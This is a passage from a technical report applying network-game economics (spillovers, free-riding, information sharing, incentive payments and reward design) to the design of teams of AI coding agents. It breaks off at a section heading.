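Having no links, the best option under congestion, is by far the worst here. The sixth link, which added the most when efforts were complements, now does harm. Before the company adds it, two contributors each work at 1 because neither can see the other's results, while the two free-riders see both. Once the contributors are linked, each can rely on the other, and the group's total effort falls from 2 to 1. The link lowers welfare whenever each free-rider values the second unit of effort at more than half its cost. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that welfare can be higher when a network is missing some links.

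Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested the predictions on 300 participants, who played in groups of four on these five connected networks and on a triangle with one extra agent attached. Groups rarely reached an equilibrium, though they did so more often than by chance, and those that settled almost always chose a predicted one. People with more neighbours contributed less, as the theory implies. Average earnings were 12 per cent below those of the best equilibria. But the fully connected network was among the most profitable, even though its best equilibrium is worse than the ring's. One plausible reason is that earnings in a ring are high only if the right two people contribute, whereas total earnings in a fully connected group are the same whoever contributes. A designer who doubts that its agents can coordinate therefore has some reason to connect them all to each other.

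### Why two-sided networks amplify substitution

The star's two equilibria are an extreme case of a general problem. When substitution is strong enough, a network can have several equilibria. Bramoullé and Kranton note in their 2015 survey that the number can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Bramoullé and colleagues trace the multiplicity to the lowest eigenvalue of G, which is always negative if the network has any links.

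Suppose agents 1 and 3 in the ring each raise their effort slightly, and agents 2 and 4 lower theirs by the same amount. Each agent's two neighbours move the opposite way, so their changes add up to −2 times its own. This factor of −2 is the ring's lowest eigenvalue. Best replies multiply the sum of the neighbours' changes by δ. At δ = −0.6, each agent therefore wants a change 1.2 times as large as the one it made, and the pattern grows.

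Let λ_min be the lowest eigenvalue. If |δ| × |λ_min| is below 1, every such pattern dies out and the game has exactly one equilibrium. The proof uses the potential function Φ, which selfish agents act as if they were jointly maximising. Below the threshold, Φ curves downwards in every direction and has a single peak. Above it, Φ curves upwards along the alternating pattern, so its highest point must be at a boundary, where at least one agent does nothing. Every stable equilibrium then has an idle agent. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) derives a similar condition without assuming a particular form of payoff.

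At δ = −0.6, the ring has an equilibrium in which all four agents exert effort 0.455, but it is unstable. In the stable equilibria, two opposite agents exert effort 1 and the other two stop. If the links carry congestion, stopping helps because idle agents add none. Total welfare is 1 when two agents work and 0.41 when all four work equally, so a company that required equal effort from identical agents would lower their total welfare.

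Adding two links to the ring so that all four agents are connected to each other raises the lowest eigenvalue from −2 to −1. If agent 1 does more, the other three have reason to do less. But those three are linked, so each one's cutback gives the other two reason to do more, and the changes partly cancel. In the ring, agents 2 and 4 aren't linked, and their cutbacks give agents 1 and 3 reason to do even more. Substitution is strongest in networks like the ring, where the agents form two groups and links run only between the groups.

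Placement therefore matters even when every agent has the same number of links. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two ways of connecting eight firms that can copy each other's research, four in each of two regions, with three links per firm. If every firm has a link to the other region, the lowest eigenvalue is −3. If half the firms swap that distant link for another local one, it is about −2.24. When |δ| is between 1/3 and 1/2.24, the first network's only stable outcome has a few firms doing the research for the rest, while in the second, research is spread across both regions. A company that wants all its research agents to keep searching should link them within teams. (Two-sided networks have their uses too, and can even be the best choice for a designer who also controls incentives.)

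These stability results assume that agents adjust gradually, but software agents may all respond at once. Suppose four fully connected agents with δ = −0.5 start at zero effort. Each sees the others doing nothing and jumps to 1, then sees the others at 1 and drops back to zero. This cycle repeats forever, although the game has a single equilibrium, in which each agent's effort is 0.4. The stricter condition |δ|ρ(G) < 1 is enough for simultaneous best replies to converge from any starting point. Staggering the agents' updates would be an easy precaution.

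A new link between substitutes never raises the highest total effort possible in equilibrium, although an individual agent may respond by working more. When every agent's standalone benefit is 1, Φ at an equilibrium equals half the total effort. The new link subtracts |δ|x_i x_j from Φ, so it cannot raise the maximum of Φ or, therefore, the highest total equilibrium effort. This result depends only on best replies, so it holds for both congestion and public goods.

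### Agents that choose their own providers

In *The Law of the Few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2010) try to explain why most people get most of their information from a few others who are otherwise much like them. In an early study of 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, only about a fifth were opinion leaders. In the model, identical agents choose how much information to gather and whom to link to. Each link costs k. The payoff is otherwise that of a local public good, where a neighbor's information substitutes perfectly for an agent's own.

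If the cost of a link, k, is above the cost of doing the work, c, everyone works alone. If k is below c, the 2008 draft by Galeotti and Goyal proves that in every strict equilibrium, where any agent would lose by changing its choices, a small core gathers all the information. The other agents only link to each member of the core. With a core of one, the network is a star in which the outer agents bear the cost of the links.

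The cost of a unit of effort, c, and the cost of a link, k, limit the size of the core. A link to an agent working at x_j saves cx_j in effort costs, so it is worth having only if x_j is at least k/c. The core's efforts add up to 1, the amount a lone agent would gather, so the core has at most c/k members. If a link costs 0.3c, the core has at most three members, however large the group is.

The star uses links efficiently but produces too little information. The provider stops at 1 because it counts only its own benefit. With Rosenkranz and Weitzel's payoff, a planner would have the centre of a four-agent star work at 7, raising the total payoff before link costs from 164 to 347. No rearrangement of links would make a selfish provider work that much.

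Providers may also be unwilling to take on the role. *Superstars Need Social Benefits* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, 2013) reports an experiment in which stars formed more readily and lasted better when people gained something from being linked to. *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks* (Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2015) reports another in which participants invested less in total but formed more links when links were cheaper. Each could still draw on about as much investment as before, and welfare rose. Free-riding doesn't always reduce welfare, because some of the effort it removes is duplicated.

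### A shared bottleneck

Agents can help each other through their links and still compete for something they all use, such as a common compute budget. In the model of Ballester and colleagues, the uniform substitution term γ represents this competition. With β and all standalone benefits equal to 1, total effort is B/(1 + γB), where B is the sum of the agents' Bonacich centralities. Total effort therefore stays below 1/γ however many links the company adds.

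With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the company's four agents earn:

| | Shared budget | Separate budgets |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 1.12 | 1.82 |
| All connected | 1.82 | 3.44 |

The second column assumes that splitting the budget removes the crowding between agents and leaves each agent's own cost of effort at ½(1 + γ)x_i². Connecting everyone adds 0.70 when the budget is shared, compared with 2.08 when there is no crowding at all. Crowding also lowers the highest price per link at which connecting everyone beats connecting no one, from 0.347 to 0.116. At γ = 1, connecting everyone adds only 0.02. The company may do better to spend money on splitting the budget first, since splitting it also makes the links worth more.

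When δ and γ are equal and everyone is connected, help and crowding cancel for every pair, and selfish play reaches the welfare optimum. This is consistent with the earlier limit on what links can do, because the total, 1.82, is only what the agents would earn with separate budgets and no links. The links only offset the crowding that the designer left in place.

A link can now hurt agents outside it. If only agents 1 and 2 are linked, their payoffs rise from 0.281 to 0.336 each, while those of agents 3 and 4 fall from 0.281 to 0.272 because agents 1 and 2 use more of the budget. Hiller shows that selfish agents can now work too much as well as too little, and that both can happen in one network. In a star with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the centre should work more because it helps three others. Each leaf should work less because it crowds out the other two leaves by more than it helps the centre.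 Hiller also finds that the all-or-nothing rule for equally priced links can fail under congestion, at least when the designer sets effort.

Strong help within teams can even lead one team to push another out. Bramoullé and colleagues give an example with two separate groups of three, which they interpret as criminals who help their friends and compete for victims. In this report's notation, with a_i = 1, β = 1 and γ = 1, all six agents work at 0.164 when δ = 0.45. When δ rises to 0.525, that equilibrium becomes unstable. One group then works at 0.339 per agent and the other stops, because the first group's activity makes the other's work unprofitable. The groups are identical, so which one survives depends on their starting efforts. If the groups were two customers' agents sharing one compute budget, better collaboration tools could leave one customer with no service.

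### A test for each proposed link

Before linking agent j to agent i, a designer can run agent i four times, with j's output absent or present and with i's own effort at its usual level or slightly above. Comparing scores at the usual level shows whether j's work is good or bad for i. Comparing what the extra effort adds, with and without j's output, shows whether i will respond by working more or less. For the payoffs in this section, with each agent's usual effort at 1 and an increase of 0.1, the runs would give:

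| What the link carries | i's score without j's work, then with it | Change from i's extra effort without j's work, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| Help (δ = 0.1) | 0.5, then 0.6 | −0.005, then +0.005 |
| Rivalry (δ = −0.3) | 0.5, then 0.2 | −0.005, then −0.035 |
| An invitation to free-ride (δ = −1) | 13.9, then 43.2 | −0.1, then −1.2 |

The second comparison predicts something only if the score includes the cost of effort and the agent can choose its effort. Even then, it shows only what would benefit the agent. Public-goods experiments with language models are needed to test whether they actually free-ride when doing so benefits them.

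If a link lets one agent help another, the designer should add it whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, after checking that the two agents don't draw on a bottleneck that others need. If the link reflects rivalry, the designer should find the resource the agents share and split it, because closing a message channel won't stop two agents from editing the same file. If the link invites free-riding, the designer also needs to know what agent i contributes now. If i produces little that others use, giving it access to j's work avoids duplication. If other agents depend on i, the designer should withhold j's results from i, or send them directly to the agents who would otherwise lose out when i slows down.

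## What if the designer controls only who sees what?

Withholding one agent's bug list from another changes which agents affect each other, but many operators can't make that kind of change. If four agents edit the same files or draw on the same budget, they affect each other whatever they can read, and the operator may be able to decide only who can read whose messages or memory.

### When more visibility changes nothing

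In the basic game, every agent knows the payoffs and the whole interaction network, so it can work out the equilibrium. It learns nothing new from seeing the others' effort, so its best reply and payoff stay the same.

This holds when agents all choose once, at the same time. If agent 1 of a linked pair with δ = 0.1 commits first, and agent 2 sees its effort before choosing, agent 1 works at 1.122 instead of 1.111 because it knows that agent 2 will work more if it does. In repeated play, agents can reward or punish only what they see. They may also imitate what they see instead of working out a best reply. Ilami and Heydari's experiment varied who could observe whom. Visibility also matters when agents are unsure of the payoffs, the case economists have worked out in most detail.

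### What an agent knows alone and what others also know

Suppose every agent's standalone benefit is θ, the value of a unit of work on the next release, and no agent knows θ. Agent i has a private signal s_i from its own tests, and all agents read a public signal y on a shared board. Each signal equals θ plus independent, normally distributed noise. The public signal has precision p and each private signal has precision q, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the noise. If the agents know nothing else about θ, agent i's best estimate of it is (py + qs_i)/(p + q).

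Write E_i for what agent i expects given its two signals. Its best reply is

x_i = E_i[θ] + δ Σ_j g_ij E_i[x_j]

so it has to estimate θ and also predict what its neighbours will do. Let all n agents be connected, and let r = δ(n − 1), which is how much an agent's effort rises when the others' average effort rises by 1. For the company's four agents with δ = 0.1, r is 0.3. In equilibrium,

x_i = 1/(1 − r) × [py + (1 − r)qs_i] / [p + (1 − r)q]

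The factor 1/(1 − r) is the usual amplification by spillovers. The other factor is a weighted average of the two signals, in which complements reduce the weight on the private one. If both signals are equally precise, an agent that only wanted to estimate θ would weight them equally, but in the game it puts 59 per cent of the weight on the public signal.

The walk series explains why. Agent i's private signal has a weight of ½ in its estimate of θ. Agent j has not seen that signal, so the signal's weight falls to ¼ in agent i's guess about agent j's estimate, and to ⅛ in agent i's guess about agent j's guess about another agent's estimate. The estimate and the guesses enter agent i's effort multiplied by 1, 0.3, 0.09 and so on, with another factor of 0.3 for each further step of a walk. At each step, the weight that the private signal loses goes to the public signal.

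The effect reverses when the agents' efforts are substitutes. With δ = −0.3, r is −0.9 and each agent puts 34 per cent of its weight on the public signal. It relies more on what the others don't know, because it prefers not to work hard when they do.

### When a noisy public signal does harm

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows that relying on shared information can make everyone worse off. It uses a payoff based on Keynes's comparison of financial markets to a beauty contest. Many small agents each choose an action. Each agent's loss has two parts: the distance of its action from θ, with weight 1 − r, and the distance of its action from other agents' actions, with weight r. The second part is zero-sum, so total welfare depends only on how close the actions are to θ.

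If everyone knows θ, everyone chooses it, which is also the best outcome. With noisy signals, the agents choose the weighted average above, without the factor 1/(1 − r). Their average squared error is

[p + (1 − r)²q] / [p + (1 − r)q]²

A more precise private signal always reduces this error. A more precise public signal increases it when

p/q < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

which is possible only if r is above ½. Take q = 1 and r = ¾. With no public signal the error is 1. A public signal with a precision of ⅛ raises it to 1.33, although the same signal would have lowered it to 0.89 if agents had weighted it by its precision. The agents are not being foolish. Each is right to expect the others to follow the board, and together they copy its mistakes.

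In a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) pointed out that the condition rarely holds. The right-hand side is at most ⅛, at r = ¾, so for the condition to hold, the public signal must have more than eight times the noise variance of a private one. He also compared having the public signal with having none. The signal helps whenever p is above (2r − 1)q, which is always less than q, so a public signal as precise as a private one is always worth having. Central banks, the case under debate, spend far more on forecasting than any single trader does.

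The reply by Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted this but added an example with correlated errors. Two agents with r = ½ have private signals that share part of their noise. An authority can publish an independent signal, or combine it with a second source that halves the noise variance but contains the agents' common error. The agents' average squared error is 0.35 with the independent signal and 0.39 with the combined signal, although the combined signal is more precise. The result depends on how heavily the second source carries the common error. If it carries that error only as heavily as the agents' own signals do, which Svensson considers the sensible benchmark, publishing the combined signal cuts the average squared error to 0.20.

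The correlated case may matter more than the original one for AI agents, because copies of the same model can make the same mistakes, and a summary that another copy writes for the shared board may repeat them. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, also find that the case against disclosure is much stronger when the authority can act directly on its information, as an operator often can.

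The harm is greater if the operator cares about the agents' average answer. Averaging four estimates partly cancels the errors in the private signals but not the error in the public one. Morris and Shin's formula for this case implies that, when the signals are equally precise, each agent should put 80 per cent of the weight on its private signal. An agent that wants to match the others puts less than 50 per cent on it.

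### Too much or too little weight on shared information

That model assumes that the group gains nothing when agents match each other, but in other games it does gain. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) therefore compares the equilibrium with an efficient use of information, defined as the rule for turning signals into actions that gives the highest expected welfare when agents cannot pool their signals.

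Each rule has its own degree of coordination, meaning how far an agent moves its action when it expects the others' average to rise by 1. In equilibrium it is r. In the beauty contest the efficient degree is zero. For the coding agents it is 2r, since a planner counts what each link does for both ends. With equally precise signals, this gives:

| Game | Weight on the public signal in equilibrium | Efficient weight |
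|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest, r = 0.3 | 59% | 50% |
| Four connected agents, δ = 0.1 | 59% | 71% |
| Four connected agents, δ = −0.3 | 34% | 26% |

Agents in the first two rows use shared information in the same way, but one group relies on it too much and the other too little. An operator can't tell from the agents' behaviour alone which group it has, as with the choice of links.

The effect of more information on welfare depends on the source of the inefficiency. If selfish play is efficient with both full and noisy information, any extra signal helps, because a planner could always add noise to an unwanted one. The beauty contest is efficient only with full information, and a more precise public signal can reduce welfare because agents coordinate more than they should. Angeletos and Pavan prove that, in games that are efficient with full information, a more precise public signal can't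 reduce welfare if actions are complements and agents coordinate no more than they should.

Even with full information, the coding agents work less than is efficient, whatever θ is. In a version of this game with many small investors, Angeletos and Pavan find that more precise public information still always raises welfare. Investors who learn that θ is high invest more, which is a change in the right direction, although they still invest too little.

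Information of any kind can make the group worse off if agents respond to it in harmful ways. Suppose a unit of work earns an agent θ, but a share λ of that reward comes out of other agents' scores. Agents who learn θ set their work to x_i = θ. Per unit of variance in θ, each agent's work then creates 1 − λ in value and takes ½ in effort. If λ is more than ½, the group would be better off if nobody could tell when the reward was high.

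### The same shared signal, helpful and harmful

An example with two agents shows both effects. The agents work on a job whose value per unit of effort is θ = 1 + s_1 + s_2, where s_1 and s_2 are independent and each is +½ or −½ with equal probability. Agent 1 sees only s_1 and agent 2 sees only s_2. The job is worth 0, 1 or 2 per unit of effort, and neither agent knows which unless they share their signals.

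If they do not share, agent i works at 1/(1 − δ) + s_i. If they share, both work at θ/(1 − δ). The average total payoffs are:

| What links the agents | Signals kept private | Signals shared |
|---|---|---|
| Help (δ = 0.1) | 1.485 | 1.852 |
| Rivalry (δ = −0.6) | 0.641 | 0.586 |

Suppose the agents are rivals and their signals disagree, so θ is 1. Without sharing, the agent with good news works at 1.125 and the other at 0.125, so there is little crowding and they earn 0.441 in total. With sharing, both work at 0.625 and the total falls to 0.391. If both signals are good, sharing makes both agents work harder, and the extra crowding lowers the total from 1.716 to 1.563. Sharing helps only when both signals are bad, because it stops the agents from wasting effort on a worthless job.

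Each agent gains from sharing here when δ is above 1 − √2, or about −0.414, so mild rivalry is no reason to withhold information from agents. Even at δ = −0.6, the information would be valuable to a company that could also decide who acts. If it gave both signals to one agent and prevented the other from acting, the average payoff would be 0.75.

### Which sharing agreements last

Agents may choose for themselves whom to share information with. In *Information sharing networks in linear quadratic games*, Currarini and Feri (2014) let each pair of agents agree, before anyone receives a signal, to show each other their signals truthfully. Every agent's action affects every other agent equally, so only the information network varies. They look for pairwise stable networks, in which no agent wants to end an agreement and no two agents want to start one.

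In the simplest case the signals are independent, as in the two-agent example, and each agent holds one piece of θ. If m agents see a given piece, each of them responds to it with a strength of

1/(1 − δ(m − 1))

Suppose the company's four agents all affect each other but share signals in a star around agent 1, so all four see agent 1's signal and only two see each of the other signals. At δ = 0.1, agents respond to agent 1's signal with a strength of 1.43 and to the other signals with a strength of 1.11. At δ = −0.5, they respond less strongly to agent 1's signal (0.40) than to the others (0.67).

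With complements, the only stable network is the one where everyone shares with everyone. This network is also the best for the coding agents, because an agent's average payoff is still half the average of its squared effort, and sharing makes efforts vary more with θ. With substitutes, agents form separate groups that share everything internally and nothing with outsiders. The groups must differ enough in size, because agents in two groups of similar size would want to link up.

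A stable network may leave every agent worse off than if nobody shared information. For four agents with δ = −0.5, three patterns are stable: no sharing, sharing among three agents but not the fourth, and sharing among all four. If an agent's information is worth 1 when nobody shares, it is worth 0.75 to each member of the group of three and 0.64 to each agent when all four share. An agent that ended one agreement in the four-agent network would fall to 0.57, because it would lose a signal that the other two could still see. Currarini and Feri note the same problem for competing firms, which would prefer no sharing to full disclosure.

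This trap arises partly because the definition of stability lets an agent end only one agreement at a time. An agent that ended all three at once would get back to 1, so software agents that can revoke every permission with one command may not stay trapped.

Correlated signals change the incentives because seeing a second signal helps an agent predict the signals it has not seen, and therefore what other agents will do, without revealing its own signal to them. In the four-agent case, an arrangement where no one shares is no longer stable once the correlation passes 0.75. But agents who already see several signals gain less from seeing another, so three agents may still leave out the fourth.

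Effects that never enter an agent's best reply can still change which sharing arrangements are stable. Currarini and Feri construct a ten-agent game with complements in which each agent wants to match θ and also to reach five times the others' average. In this game, it is stable for nine agents to share information without the tenth, whereas in the simpler game with complements, everyone shared.

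All of this assumes that agents tell the truth, and rivals may have good reasons not to. An operator depends less on an agent's honesty when it lets other agents read that agent's test logs than when it opens a message channel between them.

### Choosing whom to tell

The response formula extends to any interaction network, so an operator can use it to decide who should learn a new fact about θ. If the fact is independent of what the agents already know, each agent who learns it responds in proportion to its Bonacich centrality in the network of informed agents. Uninformed agents are excluded from this network because only informed neighbours can amplify the response.

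Suppose the four agents interact in a ring. The expected gain in total payoff, per unit of the fact's variance, is half the sum of the squared responses:

| Who learns the fact | δ = 0.1 | δ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Two opposite agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four | 3.13 | 0.78 |

When agents' actions are complements, the operator should tell everyone, or two neighbours if it can tell only two agents. When actions are substitutes, it should tell two agents who do not affect each other and leave the rest uninformed. A channel that matches the interaction network therefore helps agents who benefit each other but can harm agents who are rivals.

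### Who speaks and who listens

Permission to read does not guarantee that anyone writes clearly or reads carefully. In *Communication and influence*, Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2015) let agents choose how much effort to put into speaking and listening. Every agent i has its own state θ_i, such as the condition of its part of the code, and these states are independent. It wants its action to fit that state, with weight d_ii, and to match each other agent j's action, with weight d_ij. Before the states are known, it chooses how precisely to speak to each other agent and how precisely to listen to each, and more precision takes more effort. A message from j to i then equals θ_j plus one noise term from j's speaking and another from i's listening.

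Let b_ij be how far agent i's action moves when the message from j rises by 1, and D_i the sum of all agent i's weights. If a unit of precision costs k² on either side, the equilibrium precisions are

listening by i to j = √D_i × b_ij / k

speaking by j to i = √d_ji × b_ij / k

The listener counts everything that noise in its own action costs it. The speaker counts only how much it wants to match that one listener. If four agents each give a weight of 1 to their own state and to each colleague, D_i is 4, so they speak half as precisely as they listen. (For groups where everyone is alike, the paper's text says that this ratio is below 1/(n − 1), but its formula implies 1/√(n − 1).)

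A planner who set the precisions would make speaking and listening equally precise, and both more precise than the agents choose. Agents who want to coordinate therefore communicate too little, and speaking falls further short than listening. An operator could make speaking easier, for instance by logging each agent's work automatically. The imbalance between speaking and listening almost disappears if one report can serve all readers with no extra effort for each.

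As the cost of communication approaches zero, the agents' actions approach x = (I − Ω)⁻¹a, where Ω contains the shares d_ij/D_i and a_i is (d_ii/D_i)θ_i. This is the original network game's equilibrium formula with Ω in place of δG. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues show that if agents also care much more about matching others than about fitting their own states, their relative influence depends mainly on their eigenvector centrality in the interaction network. So when an operator lets all agents communicate at little cost, the interaction network still determines who has influence.

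When communication takes effort, strong ties between some agents affect everyone else. In a three-agent example, as agents 1 and 2 care more about matching each other, they put less effort into speaking to agent 3. Agent 3 at first listens harder, because the other two influence each other more, but later gives up listening as their messages get worse. In another example, agent 3 is better off if agents 1 and 2 cannot communicate. If the three agents work for different customers, opening a channel between two of them can worsen the service that the third agent's customer receives.

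## What can changing the agents' incentives do that changing links cannot?

Changing who is linked, or who sees what, does not make any agent care more about its neighbours' gains. This is why no choice of links could both create value and bring the four selfish coding agents to the welfare optimum. A designer who can change what agents earn for their effort can reach the optimum on any network that has one.

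### The payment that restores the optimum

Suppose the company adds p_i to agent i's payoff for every unit of effort. The agent's best reply becomes

x_i = a_i + p_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j

On a symmetric network, the optimum requires x_i = a_i + 2δ Σ_j g_ij x_j. The two agree if

p_i = δ Σ_j g_ij x_j, with every x_j at its optimal level

The right payment per unit of agent i's effort is therefore the value of that unit to i's neighbours when every agent's effort is optimal. When all four agents are connected, optimal effort is 2.5 each, so the payment is 0.1 × 3 × 2.5 = 0.75. Each agent then acts as if its standalone benefit were 1.75 and settles at an effort of 1.75/0.7 = 2.5. In the ring, the payment is 0.333. In the star, it is 0.409 for agent 1 and 0.182 for each leaf.

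If help runs only one way, the company should pay each agent for the help it gives, so g_ji replaces g_ij in the payment formula. An agent that maintains a library for the other three would get 0.340 per unit of effort, and the three agents that import it would get nothing. The payment is negative between rivals, so two linked agents with δ = −0.3 should each pay 0.1875 per unit of effort, which lowers their effort to the optimum.

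The payments can be much larger than the gain they produce. With everyone connected, they come to 7.5, while total welfare rises by 0.92. Their size doesn't matter if they are points in a score. If they are money, the company can recover them by charging each agent a fixed fee of 1.875, which doesn't change how hard the agent chooses to work. Each agent still ends up with 1.25, compared with 1.02 before the payments were introduced.

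### Finding the payment by trial

To calculate these payments in advance, the company would need to know every agent's standalone benefit. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, avoid needing this information by using the externality measured at the agents' current efforts. The operator moves each payment towards that externality, lets the agents adapt, and then measures the externality again.

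With everyone connected and no payments, each agent's effort is 1.43, and each unit of that effort is worth 0.429 to the other three. If the company pays each agent 0.429 per unit, effort rises to 2.04 and the value of each unit to the others rises to 0.612. Raising the payment to 0.612 increases effort to 2.30, and further rounds of adjustment bring it to 2.5. In this game, these adjustments converge whenever 2δρ(G) < 1, which is also the condition for an optimum to exist.

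Maheshwari and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games, payments of this kind can stop changing only at the optimum. The main assumptions are that any set of payments leads to exactly one equilibrium and that the total has a single peak. The more common method, which adjusts payments in whichever direction seems to improve the total, can stop short of the optimum. In their example of drivers choosing between two roads, nearly all the points where it can stop are inefficient. The operator does not need to know how the agents learn, but it must change the payments more slowly than the agents adapt.

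### Agents that count their neighbours' gains

The company could instead make each agent maximise its own payoff plus those of its neighbours. Agent i's effort enters neighbour j's payoff through the term δg_ji x_j x_i, so on a symmetric network this change adds δ Σ_j g_ij x_j to agent i's return on a unit of effort. This is the same correction as the payment, but nobody has to calculate it, and it adjusts automatically when the network changes.

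Partial concern for others also helps. If an agent gives its neighbours' payoffs weight w, it acts as if the spillover were (1 + w)δ. With everyone connected and w = ½, each agent's effort is 1.82 and total welfare is 4.63, which closes about 60 per cent of the gap between the selfish total and the optimum.

Designers face the same choice in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) contrasts a global reward, which gives every agent the team's score, with a local reward for each agent's own behaviour. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives an example in which agents take waste to a bin and each agent's local reward is the number of items it brought. Such a local reward corresponds to the selfish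 payoff. The global reward gives agents the right incentives in this game, but a lazy agent still gets a high reward when its teammates do well, so it may never learn that its own laziness affects the team's score.

A difference reward deals with this by subtracting what the team would have achieved without the agent:

D_i = W(x) − W(x with x_i set to 0)

The second term does not depend on agent i's effort, so the agent ranks its own options exactly as it would under the global reward. Subtracting that term removes what the others achieve without the agent, which leaves a clearer signal of its own contribution. With all four agents connected and working at the optimum, the total is 5. If one agent's effort were zero and the others did not react, the total would be 1.875, so the difference reward is 3.125. This is exactly what the agent would earn with the 0.75 payment before any fee. *Multi-agent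 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists difference rewards as one of two main approaches to working out each agent's contribution to a shared result. They take more computation because someone has to estimate what would have happened without each agent.

The four difference rewards add up to 12.5, far more than the total they are based on. The Shapley value instead divides the actual total among the agents, giving each its average contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. In the coding agents' game, a symmetric link creates 2δx_i x_j in all, and the Shapley value credits half to each end. This leaves each agent with its original payoff u_i, so agents rewarded only in this way would return to the selfish equilibrium.

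*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains planner and worker agents with credit based on Shapley values, along with rewards for the team's success and good use of tools. The team reward matters because, in the coding agents' game, giving equal weight to the Shapley value and the team's total would have the same effect as half-weight concern for neighbours, and the team's total would be 4.63.

### Which lever adds more

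For selfish agents in a ring, perfect incentives raise total welfare by 0.21, while connecting every agent to every other raises it by 0.96. Doing both raises it by 1.875, more than the two separate gains combined, because incentives raise welfare more when feedback is stronger.

For this reason, the ranking changes in larger groups. With five agents in one shared channel, the right payments add more than all the links did. Rivals gain far more from separation than from charges, so changing their incentives matters mainly when the designer cannot split what they compete for.

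These comparisons treat payments as transfers that cost the group nothing. Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, study a planner who wants more activity and has a limited budget for subsidising links or effort. In their benchmark, agents form links for reasons unrelated to the game. When feedback is close to the limit at which equilibrium breaks down, the planner should subsidise only links, because efforts are so large that subsidising each unit is expensive and an extra link is very productive. The result holds only in a limit where the budget also shrinks towards zero, and it reverses when agents consider the game in choosing their links.

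### When a link does the work of a payment

A new link and a payment can produce the same behaviour. If the company links agents i and j, agent i's best reply gains the term δx_j, where x_j is agent j's new equilibrium action. Raising agent i's standalone benefit by δx_j would add the same term. Sun and colleagues prove that any change of links has the same effect on equilibrium actions as some change in the standalone benefits of only the agents whose links change. Their key-player calculation uses this result.

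If the company adds two links to the ring so that every agent is linked to every other, everyone's effort rises from 1.25 to 1.429. It could get the same effort by keeping the ring as it is and paying each agent 0.143 per unit of effort, which is δ × 1.429.

The two new links and the payments lead the agents to act the same way, but the links create more value. With the links, the agents create a total value of 4.082. With the payments, they create 3.265 and the company pays them another 0.816, so they are equally well off in both cases.

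Changing links cannot reproduce the effect of every payment. A two-way link raises the incentives of both agents it connects, so it cannot replace a payment to only one agent. Once all agents are connected at full strength, no links are left to add, and only a payment can raise effort from 1.429 to 2.5.

The equivalence also lets a designer predict a link's effect before adding it. Suppose the link would join agents 2 and 3, two leaves of the star whose current efforts are both 1.134. If the company raised both agents' standalone benefits by 1, each agent's effort would rise by 1.0206. With the link, each agent's effort would therefore be 1.134/(1 − 0.1 × 1.0206), or 1.263. To calculate this, the designer needs only the two agents' current efforts, their responses to incentives, and δ. A company could measure the responses in a small trial of payments.

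### Spending a budget on the agents themselves

A designer might raise an agent's standalone benefit by giving it better tools or training, instead of paying it for effort. This adds to total welfare directly, unlike a transfer. In *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017) ask how to spend a limited budget this way when the network is fixed. Changing agent i's benefit from â_i to a_i uses (a_i − â_i)² of the budget C, so doubling the change to one agent uses four times as much of the budget.

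The method splits the agents' standalone benefits into principal components, which are the eigenvectors of G. If the benefits lie along one component, equilibrium efforts equal those benefits multiplied by 1/(1 − δλ), where λ is the component's eigenvalue. In the ring, the first component gives every agent the same value and has λ = 2. The last gives neighbours opposite signs and has λ = −2. At δ = 0.1, the network multiplies benefits along the first component by 1.25 and benefits along the last by 0.83. At δ = −0.3, the factors are 0.625 and 2.5.

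Equal benefits of 1 and a budget of 0.16 show how much the choice of pattern matters:

| Change in the ring | Welfare at δ = 0.1 | Welfare at δ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.125 | 0.781 |
| Everyone's benefit up by 0.2 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| Agents 1 and 3 up by 0.2, agents 2 and 4 down by 0.2 | 3.181 | 1.281 |

Under substitutes the alternating change does better, because a cut in one agent's effort encourages its neighbours.

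For any budget, let α be the square of a component's multiplier. The best plan changes the amount of each component already present in the agents' benefits by the proportion

α/(μ − α)

where μ is a number that falls as the budget grows, chosen so that the plan spends exactly C. With a small budget μ is large, and the proportions are roughly in line with the α's. As the budget grows, μ falls towards the largest α, and the component with that α takes over. This is the first component under complements and the last under substitutes, so with a large budget the agents' starting benefits hardly matter.

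The first component is eigenvector centrality. In the star at δ = 0.1, a very small budget should raise agent 1's benefit 1.33 times as much as a leaf's, and a very large one 1.73 times as much. The smaller the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, the larger the budget must be for the simple rule to be accurate. The gap is small in a network of two communities with few links between them, because the pattern that raises one community and lowers the other has nearly as large an eigenvalue as the pattern that raises everyone. The rule is then accurate only for a very large budget.

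Spending is spread across agents because of the assumption about costs. Galeotti and colleagues find that if the cost were proportional to the size of the change, the whole budget should go to one agent. Their rule for substitutes also allows negative actions. In the ring at δ = −0.3, raising some agents' benefits and lowering others' by more than 0.25 would require negative effort from agents 2 and 4. Coding agents would stop at zero effort, so the formula would no longer apply.

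The best intervention also depends on the form of the payoff. In a version with a local public good, a planner with enough money supplies the good to everyone and nobody needs to work. In *Discord and Harmony in Networks*, Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2021) study agents who want to match both their neighbours' actions and a personal favourite action. Although actions are complements, welfare is most sensitive to the last component because disagreement between neighbours does the most damage, so a designer who knew only that actions were complements would target the wrong component.

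### Changing links and incentives together

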